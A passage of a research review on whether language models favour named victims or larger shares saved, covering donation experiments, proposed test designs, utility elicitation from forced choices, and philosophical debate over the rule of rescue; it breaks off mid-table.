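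For joint evaluation, the table lists a fall in *d* from 0.14 to 0.07. The 0.14 compares the named child with the statistical victims, but the 0.07 compares the named child alone with a condition that combined the two appeals. The average in the combined condition was about halfway between the averages for the two separate appeals, so this comparison would give roughly half the original *d* whether or not the preference had weakened. When the models had to divide the money, Rokia received almost twice as much as the fund.

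Raiyan claims that arithmetic questions reduced the preference for named victims by 84%, from 0.51 to 0.08. In the text, however, 0.51 is the difference in gifts to the named child between models asked about feelings and models asked arithmetic questions, not the gap between gifts to named and unnamed victims. That gap happened to be about the same size after the questions about feelings, but those questions had widened it. Compared with the unaltered prompts in Experiments 4 and 6, the arithmetic questions narrowed the gap by only 8 or 9 cents, which is less than the baselines differ from each other.

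Utilitarian reasoning is therefore the only remedy with reasonable support, and that support comes from one experiment with one wording. Raiyan recommends telling models to reason step by step about expected impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness, but he did not test this prompt. Its topics are close to those in the standard instruction, which widened the gap from 17 to 42 cents, so it is unclear from Experiment 6 whether the recommended prompt would reduce or increase the preference for named victims.

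## Whether language models value the share of a group saved

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested proportion dominance in language models. A direct test would keep the number of people saved constant, vary the number at risk, and check whether a model valued the rescue less when the group was larger. The nearest evidence comes from one of Raiyan's donation experiments and from a game in which models decide whether to be generous to a partner. Neither involves saving part of a group at risk, so claims that models do or don't show proportion dominance are mostly guesswork.

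### Smaller gifts for larger numbers

In Experiment 7, Raiyan gave the sixteen models the usual $5 and varied the stated number of starving children in Mali: 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. The average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million. He calls this psychophysical numbing and says it replicates the human results of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues.

In the human study, however, the refugee programmes saved 4,500 lives whatever the size of the camp. Raiyan's prompts vary the number of children in need but don't specify how many a donation would save, so the models have no share to judge. The fall in their gifts as the number grows has several possible explanations. A model might assume that $5 feeds one child for a while however many others are hungry, so the share it can help shrinks. It might assume that the charity spreads the money over all the children,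 so each gets almost nothing. Or it might react to the size of the crisis without considering what the money does.

The prompt for one victim also names the child ("a child named Amara, aged 6"), while the prompt for 100,000 gives only a number, so part of the fall could be an identifiable-victim effect. Raiyan doesn't print the averages for the four middle group sizes, but his overall average implies a combined average of about $2.88 for them, if each size had roughly the same number of trials. That is 41 cents less than Amara received and 50 cents more than the 3 million received. The name could explain the 41-cent gap but not the 50-cent one, assuming that none of the larger groups had names, so the models do seem to give less as the number in need rises.

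Even if the share explained the whole fall in gifts, the preference for saving a larger share would be weak. In the formula $V = g \times s^a \times (s/N)^b$, value is proportional to $N^{-b}$ when the number saved (*s*) is fixed. If gifts are proportional to value, a fall from $3.29 to $2.38 as *N* rises from one person to 3 million gives a *b* of about 0.02. That would be barely enough to favour the larger share in the anthrax choice.

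Falling gifts also differ from diminishing sensitivity, in which each extra victim adds less than the one before but the total still rises. If concern grew with the square root of the number of victims, 100 victims would matter ten times as much as one. The models gave less in total for 3 million children than for one. Raiyan reports that a logarithmic curve fits the gifts better than a straight line (it explains 6% of the variation, against 2%) and takes this as confirmation of a concave response, the shape that diminishing sensitivity produces. But a falling logarithmic curve is convex, because it drops quickly at first and then flattens out.

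Models show ordinary diminishing sensitivity in other tasks. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each amount in isolation, their ratings rose very slowly with the amount, with power-law exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The largest amount is sixty times the smallest, so an exponent of 0.37 makes its rating about 4.5 times as high, and an exponent of 0.01 makes it only 4% higher.

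Models differed widely around the average in Experiment 7. The number of victims explained 33% of the variation in gifts for Llama 3 70B and none of it for Granite or Qwen3. Raiyan calls the flat responses "total scale neglect", but Granite gave nearly the maximum to everyone in Experiment 1, so a ceiling effect may be responsible. Equal gifts may also be sensible, as in Experiment 8, because $5 buys the same amount of help either way.

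Half of the prompts added a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as a football stadium for 100,000 children. These comparisons raised gifts for the two largest numbers but did not remove the decline. The experiment probably used few wordings, since its 2,492 trials are close to the 2,496 that sixteen models would produce by answering twelve prompts thirteen times each. One unusual phrase could therefore noticeably shift an average.

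### Counts and percentages in a donation game

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, did vary a count and the size of the surrounding group separately, but they counted complaints about a partner's selfishness, and no lives were at stake. In their experiments, run in July 2026, a model plays an exchange game in which it can keep a credit or give it up so that its partner receives three. Before deciding, the model reads that 1, 5 or 25 participants in a study of 40, 200 or 1,000 have complained about this partner.

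One version of the prompt gives the study's size at the start and later gives only the number of reports. The other includes a percentage in the report, such as "5 of the 200 participants (2.5%)". The table shows how often DeepSeek v4-flash, with reasoning mode on, gave its partner the credit. Each figure comes from about 24 decisions.

| Reports | Count only, 40 participants | Count only, 200 | Count only, 1,000 | Percentage, 40 participants | Percentage, 200 | Percentage, 1,000 |
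|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 29% | 67% | 96% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 25% | 17% | 30% | 75% | 79% |
| 25 | 21% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 33% | 54% |

With percentages, the model usually gave the credit more often when the same number of complaints came from a larger group. It also gave the credit at similar rates when the percentages matched, 30% of the time for 5 of 40 and 33% for 25 of 200 (both 12.5%). In a further test with three reports, it never gave the credit when the study had 8 participants, but did so in 50% of decisions with 40, 71% with 200 and 88% with 1,000.

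When no percentages were given, Wu and Xiao detected no effect of group size in any of the four models they tested. Three of the models became less generous as the number of reports rose. DeepSeek's model responded to whether there were any reports, but not clearly to how many there were.

Their statistical model has the same structure as the formula. If *s* is the number of reports and *N* the number of participants, then $s^a(s/N)^b = s^{a+b}N^{-b}$, so the coefficient on the count is *a* + *b* and the coefficient on group size is −*b*. Here *a* and *b* describe the odds of keeping the credit. For DeepSeek's model with percentages, the coefficients are 0.66 for the count and −0.48 for group size, so *b* is 0.48 and *a* is 0.18. Because *a* isn't reliably different from zero, the model may have responded to the percentage alone. For Claude Sonnet 5 with counts only, the coefficients are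 0.48 and 0.00, so *b* is zero and only the count affects the odds.

In the count-only version, the uncertainty intervals for the other three models extend up to a *b* of 0.17, 0.36 and 0.19, so they don't rule out a modest effect of group size. Claude's response to percentages depends almost entirely on one combination. It never gave the credit when 25 of 40 participants had complained, but it did in nearly every other decision.

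The percentage results don't show proportion dominance, because the percentage is useful evidence about how the partner will behave. A partner who has upset 25 of 40 people is probably less trustworthy than one who has upset 25 of 1,000. In a rescue, however, the share saved doesn't change how many people survive. The prompt also puts the model in round 3 of 5, with one partner per round, so 25 people could not all have lost out to the same partner in earlier rounds. This inconsistency might have affected the answers.

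The two versions also differ in more than the percentage. The reports with percentages state plainly that the partner kept the credit, while the count-only reports are milder. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that the sentences aren't matched and rely mainly on comparisons within each version. Adding the percentage also puts the group size beside the count, and that placement alone might have led the models to use it. A test with lives at stake would need to vary the percentage and the placement of the group size separately.

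### What happens when questions share a chat

Another design choice is whether to ask the questions in separate chats or all in one. This choice affected the results of an informal early test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model now long outdated. The model had to suggest what percentage of revenue a company should spend on a problem that cost each affected employee a day's work a week. In separate chats, its suggestions stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25% of the workforce, and they barely changed when the affected employees couldn't work at all. When all the questions appeared in one chat, from the smallest problem to the largest, the suggested spending became consistent with the scale of the problem.

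This was a test of scope insensitivity. The company's workforce stayed the same size, so the share affected and the number affected rose together, and the answers can't separate their effects. It still matters whether the questions were asked in separate chats or a shared one, because a model with its earlier answers in context can adjust the next one to match. This makes a shared chat close to joint evaluation, in which options are judged side by side. To measure how a model values each rescue on its own, researchers would have to start a new chat for each one.

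### A direct test

The missing experiment would be easy to run. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) already lists values fitted to outcomes such as "60 humans saved", but those outcomes don't mention how many people were at risk. A direct test could describe three rescues that each save 90 people, from groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Every prompt would give the same cost and certainty of success, and say that everyone not rescued dies. The model would rate each rescue in a separate chat. Comparing the first rescue with a fourth that saves 900 of 1,000 people would show how much the model responds to the number saved when the share stays at 90%.

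This fourth rescue is necessary because ratings may not be proportional to value. The money ratings above were heavily compressed, and ratings of lives could be too. Suppose that a rating *R* equals $V^c$, where *c* is an unknown amount of compression. The comparisons then give

$$\frac{R(90 \text{ of } 100)}{R(90 \text{ of } 10{,}000)} = 100^{bc} \qquad \frac{R(900 \text{ of } 1{,}000)}{R(90 \text{ of } 100)} = 10^{ac}$$

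Dividing *bc* by *ac* cancels the compression *c* and leaves *b*/*a*, the weight of the share relative to the number.

| Rescue | Share saved | Invented average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 60 |
| 90 of 1,000 | 9% | 54 |
| 90 of 10,000 | 0.9% | 48.6 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 75 |

The rating falls by 10% each time the group becomes ten times as large, which makes *bc* about 0.046. It rises by 25% when ten times as many people survive, which makes *ac* about 0.097. So *b*/*a* is about 0.47. The rescue from 1,000 people tests the formula. If the rating fell sharply between 100 and 1,000 but not between 1,000 and 10,000, no single value of *b* would describe the model.

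A forced choice between saving 90 of 100 people and 120 of 1,200 would then test whether this preference can lead a model to save fewer people. A model should choose the smaller rescue if its *b*/*a* is above 0.13, so a model with these ratings should save thirty fewer people. Increasing the number saved in the larger rescue while keeping its share at 10% would show how strong the preference is. The model should switch once the larger rescue saves $90 \times 9^{0.47}$ people, or about 254 of 2,540. A switch near that point would be good evidence that the ratings and the choices reflect the same preference. They may not in people, since Bartels found no relationship between the two formats among his students.

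Researchers would need a precise rating scale, because a preference strong enough to decide the forced choice might produce almost no difference between ratings given in separate chats. A model's ratings might grow with the number saved at an exponent of 0.37, the highest in the money study. If *b*/*a* is exactly 0.13, that model will rate saving 90 of 100 people about 25% higher than saving 90 of 10,000. At the lowest exponent, 0.01, the difference is only 0.6%, which a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 would probably miss. Such a scale would also create a ceiling effect if the model gave every rescue a 10. Asking how much money the rescue deserves, with no upper limit, would avoid the ceiling and allow for small differences.

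The test could also include the refugee scenario of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two studies from the Fetherstonhaugh paper with new participants in *Numbing or sensitization?*, so researchers could compare models with more than one human sample. The test should use other scenarios too, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment and the answer people tend to give.

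### Adding a name to the same rescues

Varying whether these rescues name a victim would address a problem in the existing donation experiments, where a named child is also a group of one. Each prompt would mention one of the 90 people who will survive. Half of the prompts would call her "a six-year-old girl", and the other half would give her name, Amara, and her age. The number of people saved, the size of the group and all other details would stay the same.

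If the name only makes the rescue more appealing, it should raise the rating by the same percentage in all three groups. With a 10% increase, the invented ratings for the rescues of 90 people would become 66, 59.4 and 53.5, and *b* would be unchanged. Jenni and Loewenstein's reference-group explanation, in which an identified victim forms a group of her own, instead predicts that the model would give less weight to the people around Amara, so the ratings would fall less as the group grew. If they were 66, 64 and 62, for example, naming her would have reduced *b* by roughly two-thirds.

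One name among 90 survivors might have little effect on the model. A more sensitive test could describe saving one person from groups of 1, 100 and 10,000, with and without naming that person. In the group of one, the name can't change the share saved, so any increase in the rating would have to come from the name.

### Results that would count against the effect

The clearest evidence against proportion dominance would be equal ratings for the three rescues of 90 people and a higher rating for the rescue of 900. This would show that the model responds to the number saved and ignores the size of the group. If the model rated all four rescues equally, the result would be uninformative, because the model might be insensitive to scope or at the top of its scale. Ratings that rose with the size of the group would also be evidence against the effect. A model might give such ratings if it treated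 rescues in larger disasters as more important.

The wording of the share could also change the conclusion. Researchers could state the group size in an earlier sentence, write "90 of 1,000", or write "90 of 1,000 (9%)". If the ratings differed only in the version with a percentage, the result would resemble that of the donation game, and the best explanation might be that the model reacts to a printed percentage. Real disaster reports often give a death toll without percentages, so an effect limited to that version would matter less in practice.

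After each rating, researchers should ask the model to estimate how many people the rescue will save, since many students in the water-plane study got this wrong. If the model estimates that fewer people will be saved in the larger group, its lower rating for that group could reflect the number of lives saved rather than the share of the group saved.

The forced choice by itself shows only whether *b*/*a* is above or below 0.13. A second choice, between saving 90 of 100 and 90 of 1,200, would show whether the model uses the share to decide when the number saved is the same. Researchers should also swap the order of the options, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

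Researchers should test models on dozens of emergencies, such as floods, mine collapses and epidemics, and vary the group sizes while keeping the shares saved the same, rather than repeat one prompt thousands of times. Some prompts should leave out the instruction to answer as a human participant would. If a model preferred larger shares only with that instruction, this would be evidence that it can imitate people who have the preference, but weak evidence that it would make the same choice when asked for advice.

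## Forced choices between numbers of lives, and whether they predict behaviour

A single forced choice shows which of two rescues a model picks, but not how strongly it prefers it. Researchers can estimate the strength by presenting many outcomes in overlapping pairs and recording how often the model picks each. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. It also compared numbers of lives, and estimated how many people of one nationality a model would trade for one person of another.

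### From choices to a scale

Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model must reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues usually repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because models sometimes favour one letter.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome (how much the chooser values it) as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Every choice works like drawing one value from each curve and picking the outcome with the higher value. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is therefore

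$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns a distance into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If both variances are 1, a gap of 0.69 between the averages gives 69%, and a gap of 2 gives 92%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. Researchers then check whether these also predict choices that they left out of the fit.

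A scale like this makes sense only if the choices are consistent. If a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, the three could not be ranked. Such cycles occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applied the same method to seven newer ones, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

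### Why a logarithmic curve still favours more lives

For outcomes that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues drew a curve through the fitted utilities. If *s* is the number saved, the curve for group *X* is

$$U_X(s) = k_X \ln s + c_X$$

where *c* is the utility of saving one person and *k* sets how fast utility grows with the number. They report that this curve often fits very well, and they leave out groups for which it doesn't.

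Suppose *k* is 1 and *c* is 0. Saving 10 people has a utility of 2.30 and saving 20 has a utility of 3.00, a gain of 0.69 after rounding. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises utility from 6.91 to 7.60, also a gain of 0.69. The first step saves ten more people and the second saves a thousand more, so each extra life adds a hundred times as much utility in the first step.

The logarithmic utility curve always rises, so apart from occasional noise, a model with these utilities would always choose the larger rescue. It would save 1,001 people over 1,000. It would also save 120 of 1,200 people over 90 of 100, because utility depends only on the number saved, not the number at risk. A logarithmic curve is therefore evidence of diminishing sensitivity, not proportion dominance.

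*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* directly tested whether models prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. For each model, it measured the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility within a single religion, nationality or animal species. The correlation averaged 0.9998, where 1 would mean that every larger number had a higher utility. So when models compare options side by side without being told the size of the endangered group, they almost always prefer to save the larger number.

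Diminishing sensitivity can still lead a model to save fewer people on average when the outcome is uncertain. A model might have to choose between saving 100 people for certain and taking an even chance of saving either 1,000 or only one. The gamble saves about 500 people on average, but on a logarithmic curve its average utility is 3.45, compared with 4.61 for the certain rescue. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. If this also holds for lives, a model with a logarithmic curve would choose to save the 100 people.

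However, the curve may reflect consistency as well as value, because the fitted distances depend partly on how often a model picks the larger number. A model that counted every life equally but compared large numbers less precisely could make as many mistakes between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 10 and 20, and its choices would produce the same curve. The gamble could help to distinguish this model from one that values additional lives less, since a model that counted every life equally should usually choose the gamble.

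### Exchange rates between groups

To find an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues look for the numbers at which two groups have the same utility. If both curves have the same *k*, the rate is

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} = e^{(c_1 - c_2)/k}$$

They report that GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright.

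An exchange rate of ten to one between nationalities can come from an extreme preference between them or from a weak response to numbers. Suppose that one life in the first country has a utility 0.23 higher than one life in the second. The exchange rate is 1.26 if *k*, the strength of the response to numbers, is 1, but it is 10 if *k* is 0.1. The published rate doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

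Small errors in the fitted utilities can cause large errors in such rates when *k* is low, as an example from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* shows. Kimi K2.5's fitted utilities are 2.36 for saving 60 humans, 1.82 for saving 2 humans and 1.79 for saving 60 African elephants. A logarithmic curve through the two human values has a *k* of about 0.16, and on that curve the 60 elephants are worth about 1.7 people. If the elephants' utility were 0.1 higher, they would be worth about 3.1 people.

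### The person trade-off and the value of a statistical life

Health economists often ask people directly for exchange rates between benefits. In a person trade-off question, they describe a programme that helps a given number of people in one way, then ask how many people another programme would have to help in a different way to be equally good. Someone who says that curing 200 people of deafness is as good as saving 10 lives values saving one life as much as 20 cures.

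Proportion dominance can distort the answer. Suppose that one programme saves 90 of the 100 people with a rare disease, and another saves people from a disease that threatens 10,000. Someone who counts lives will say that the second programme must save 90 people to be equally good. In the formula $V = g \times s^a \times (s/N)^b$, someone with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.13 will instead ask for

$$90 \times 100^{b/(a+b)} \approx 153$$

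A researcher who overlooked the group sizes might conclude that this person considers a death from the rare disease 1.7 times as bad. If the groups were equally large, the answer would return to 90.

Naming a victim has a similar effect. If the name multiplies value by 1.5 and the share of the group saved has no influence (*g* = 1.5, *b* = 0), one named child is worth 1.5 anonymous children. If *b* is instead 0.13 and the anonymous children are among 1,000 at risk, one named child is worth about 3.2 of them. Without the name, the child would still be worth about 2.2 of them, because saving a group of one saves the whole group.

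The value of a statistical life is an exchange rate between money and small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody knows in advance whose death that would be, and the $5 million isn't the price of any particular person's life.

The starting risk can distort this figure. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 prevents the same number of deaths whether the starting risk is 2 in 10,000 or 20 in 10,000, but it halves the first risk and removes only a twentieth of the second. With *b* at 0.13, people who would pay $500 for the first reduction would pay about $371 for the second, and the value of a statistical life would fall from $5 million to $3.7 million. Someone who responded only to the percentage would pay $50 for the second, which implies a value of $500,000.

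If the same 10,000 people learned that the person about to die was a named neighbour, and *g* were 1.5, they would pay $7.5 million in total. A government that used this figure to plan road safety would be valuing statistical victims at the amount people would pay to save a named person.

### Choosing a life for oneself

Economists often infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, list several problems with this. People who take such jobs may have unusual preferences, the jobs differ in ways researchers can't observe, and people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Their method avoids probabilities by asking people to choose between two complete life stories.

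The stories are several paragraphs long and cover work, family, friendships and the cause of death. Abdel Haq and colleagues randomly varied details such as household income and age at death (from 60 to 90). They collected 29,748 choices from 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

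Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. The reported correlations imply that GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The model could agree more often without understanding people better than they understand each other, because its answers are less noisy than theirs. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time.

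The exchange rates between income and years of life were less stable than the choices. The weight on a longer life divided by the weight on income was 45% higher for GPT-5.4's direct answers than for people, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model reasoned first, the ratio was 127% higher than for people, a statistically significant difference. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting which story a person would pick, but worse at matching how people trade income for years of life.

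These results are weak evidence about whom a model would save. Everyone was choosing a life for themselves, so the choices involved no strangers in danger and no comparison between numbers of people. Someone can value their own longevity highly and still help a named stranger more than an anonymous one. In addition, the aim was to find out whether a model can reveal what people prefer, rather than what it would choose in its own role.

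### When a model always answers with the same letter

The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4. When it answered directly, the effect of seeing a story first was about five times as strong as in people, and in the opposite direction. Researchers usually handle order effects by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the answers. If a model answers A both times, it has chosen each outcome once, and the average is 50%.

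Mazeika and colleagues interpret such an average as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. This is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the options and that it preferred the car and $3,000 about equally. They also show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate, but this is weaker evidence, because averaging would remove the noise from same-letter answers whether the model was indifferent or its answers didn't depend on the question.

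Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that averaging over swapped labels can make a bias towards one label look like indifference between the options. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about workplace decisions and values, 40 times each, with the labels swapped half the time. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, whichever option B labelled. It therefore chose each option exactly 50% of the time, the same average as a model with no preference between them.

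The results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. They scored how one-sided its choices were from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (always the same option).

| Model and access | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders | One-sidedness of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription command-line program | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct programming interface | 39% | 0.66 |
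| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, restricted client | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.63 |

Someone who tested DeepSeek's model only through the restricted client might have called it neutral on all 18 dilemmas. Won and colleagues don't treat the model's answers in the reasoning condition as its true values. They recommend reporting the share of same-letter answers beside every average and comparing it with the 34% that an indifferent model would produce by chance.

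None of their dilemmas concerned numbers of lives, but the problem could easily affect such choices. In the logarithmic example, a model with both variances equal to 1 chose 20 lives over 10 in 69% of trials, which is a mild preference. A model could get the same 69% by choosing the larger number in 38% of trials and answering A regardless of the options in the other 62%. Averaging over the two option orders would then hide a strong preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports nearly perfect rank correlations, so same-letter answers probably did not dominate there, though they could still have shrunk the distances between utilities.

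Refusals can also be mistaken for indifference. Through the direct interface, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a single letter in 74 of 720 trials, sometimes on the grounds that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. Won and colleagues excluded these replies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* instead counts any reply without a clear choice as half a vote for each option, so a model that refused to rank human lives would appear to value them equally.

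### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Models can express different priorities when asked in a format other than a forced choice. In *FairFund-Bench*, fourteen models rated single aid requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among them. The names in the requests suggested the applicants' race and gender.

When the models rated requests one at a time, applicants with Black, Hispanic and Asian names scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than those with White names. In the rankings, applicants with Asian names came slightly below those with White names, while applicants with Black and White names did not differ. These effects are very small, but a researcher who used only one format could report a bias for or against applicants with Asian names, depending on the format.

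The division of money in *FairFund-Bench* depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the applicants' circumstances also differed, equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. These results can't show whether the models recognised the first version as a test of bias or treated identical requests equally because that is fair.

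The cause of the hardship had a much larger effect, in the same direction in all three formats. For example, people who blamed their hardship on a choice such as quitting a job received $691 more than people who blamed it on something more stigmatised, such as drinking.

A choice between saving "90 of 100" people and "120 of 1,200" is also easy to recognise as a test. A model might choose to save the 120 there, yet favour the larger share in a long relief plan where the two rescues differ in many other ways. Researchers could check this by putting the same numbers in realistic plans and varying which rescue has which details across prompts. This would let them measure the effect of the share without making any single prompt look like a test.

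### Whether preferred outcomes change behaviour

People usually try harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether language models do too. After fitting utilities for seven models, the researchers asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

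Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved in three of the four sets, and political policies in the fourth. Three other models then judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce more wins. Entries written for the chance to save 1,000 people were no better than entries written for a competition with nothing at stake.

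The models were able to write better entries, and the judges could detect the improvement. Entries written with a strong appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. Entries from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2% against entries from prompts that called it "skilled". When winning would pay for something harmful, entries won only 40.5% against those from a prompt with no stated outcome, so the models did respond to some consequences.

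This is fairly strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives for writing, although the interval allows a small effect. It is weaker evidence about rescues, because a model that writes no better when lives are at stake might still choose the larger rescue when it has to allocate ambulances. The outcomes also differed in both who was saved and how many, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number.

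Other evidence on the link between preferences and behaviour is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. This doesn't directly contradict the result for writing, because persistence and writing quality are different measures.

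A model's preferences can also change when it has to interact with someone else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. Models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in their answers than in their game choices. A model's exchange rate between lives might shift in the same way when it has other goals.

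Testing this for rescues would require a task in which the model's decisions determine who gets help. Researchers could have the model run a simulated relief operation with a limited budget, vary the number of people each mission would save, and estimate an exchange rate from its spending. They could then compare that rate with the one from the same model's forced choices.

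## Whether favouring named victims or larger shares is a mistake

Researchers who call these two patterns biases usually assume that every life saved counts equally. On that assumption, either pattern is a mistake whenever it leads someone to save fewer people. Some philosophers think the assumption is incomplete and have defended some of the choices that psychologists treat as errors.

### Why both look like errors

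A statistical victim is a real person whom nobody can identify yet. If a town cancels a vaccination programme and ten more children die, their deaths are just as bad even though the council couldn't have known which children would die. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler applied this reasoning to HIV in 2009. Preventing infections may save more lives than spending the same money on people who already have AIDS, but nobody can say in advance whose lives prevention will save. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes their claim that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

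The case against going by shares is similar. Someone who survives a flood gains the rest of their life, whether 100 people were in danger or 10,000. The share also depends on where the person describing the flood draws the boundary. Suppose the chooser knows that a team can save 90 of the 100 people in danger in one valley, or 120 of the 1,200 in another, and that the 120 all live in a hamlet of 150. If the briefing gives only one group size for each option, its writer could describe the second as saving 120 of 1,200 or 120 of 150.

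If the briefing gives the two rescues as "90 of 100" and "120 of 1,200", a chooser with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 in the formula values the smaller rescue 1.16 times as much as the larger one, and so saves 90 people. If it gives the second rescue as "120 of 150", the ratio falls to 0.77 and the chooser saves 120, although the same people would live and die under each option as before. Someone with a *b* above about 2.4 would still choose the 90, but would switch to the 120 if the briefing counted only the houses that the team can reach and gave the second rescue as "120 of 120".

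Jenni and Loewenstein compare two diseases. One kills everyone in the 10% of the population who are susceptible to it, and the other kills 10% of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Each would kill 100 people in a town of 1,000, and Jenni and Loewenstein think it probably makes no sense to treat the two differently. A geneticist might discover that the second disease kills only people with a certain gene. It would then fit the description of the first disease, but the same people would die.

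### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986. *The rule of rescue* (2003) describes it as the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. But feeling an imperative doesn't show that it is right, and following it can be expensive. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, gives the example of enzyme treatments for rare inherited diseases, which can cost up to €350,000 per patient per year. A health service could probably prevent more deaths by spending the money elsewhere.

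Verweij's best argument for the rule is about solidarity. In 2010, rescuers spent 69 days and between $10 million and $20 million to free 33 miners trapped 700 metres underground in Chile. Verweij asks whether the money would have been better spent on preventing accidents if only three had been trapped. Even if prevention would save more lives, abandoning the miners would damage a community whose members see a threat to a few as a threat to all. The rescue therefore has value beyond the number of people it saves.

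This defence applies only where such a community exists. Patients with a rare disease seldom belong to one, and a person's place in a community can depend on popularity or family influence. Verweij therefore rejects the rule as a basis for allocating health care. The defence also does little to justify a donor in Pittsburgh preferring Rokia to other hungry children, since the donor has no closer tie to her than to them.

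### Concentrated risk

Another defence is that people in greater danger have stronger claims to help. In Żuradzki's example of five women, Alice will certainly die without help, and so will one of the other four, but nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown woman. Each of the four has a 75% chance of surviving without help. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, argues that this concentration of risk matters morally. If the unknown victim were one of 100 women instead of four, each would face only a 1% risk, and the case for saving Alice would be stronger.

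Żuradzki objects that the same concern for fair chances sometimes favours the unidentified person. Suppose five people, including Anthony, will die without help, and the rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. Saving Anthony gives the others no chance, while choosing among the other four gives each of them a 25% chance. Someone who wants to spread chances fairly should therefore save one of the four, even though Anthony will die.

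The philosopher Caspar Hare questions whether a chance of survival is valuable in itself. Once a person has died or survived, the odds they had make little difference to how well off they are. If only survival matters, Alice and the unknown woman each stand to lose the same thing.

### What each person can object to

According to contractualism, a theory T. M. Scanlon developed, the rightness of an action depends on whether people could justify it to everyone affected. An action is wrong if every principle that allows it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual complaints and don't add up many small ones to outweigh one large one. They disagree about whether to compare the complaints people have before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post).

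Johann Frick uses the ex ante view to defend giving priority to identified victims. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
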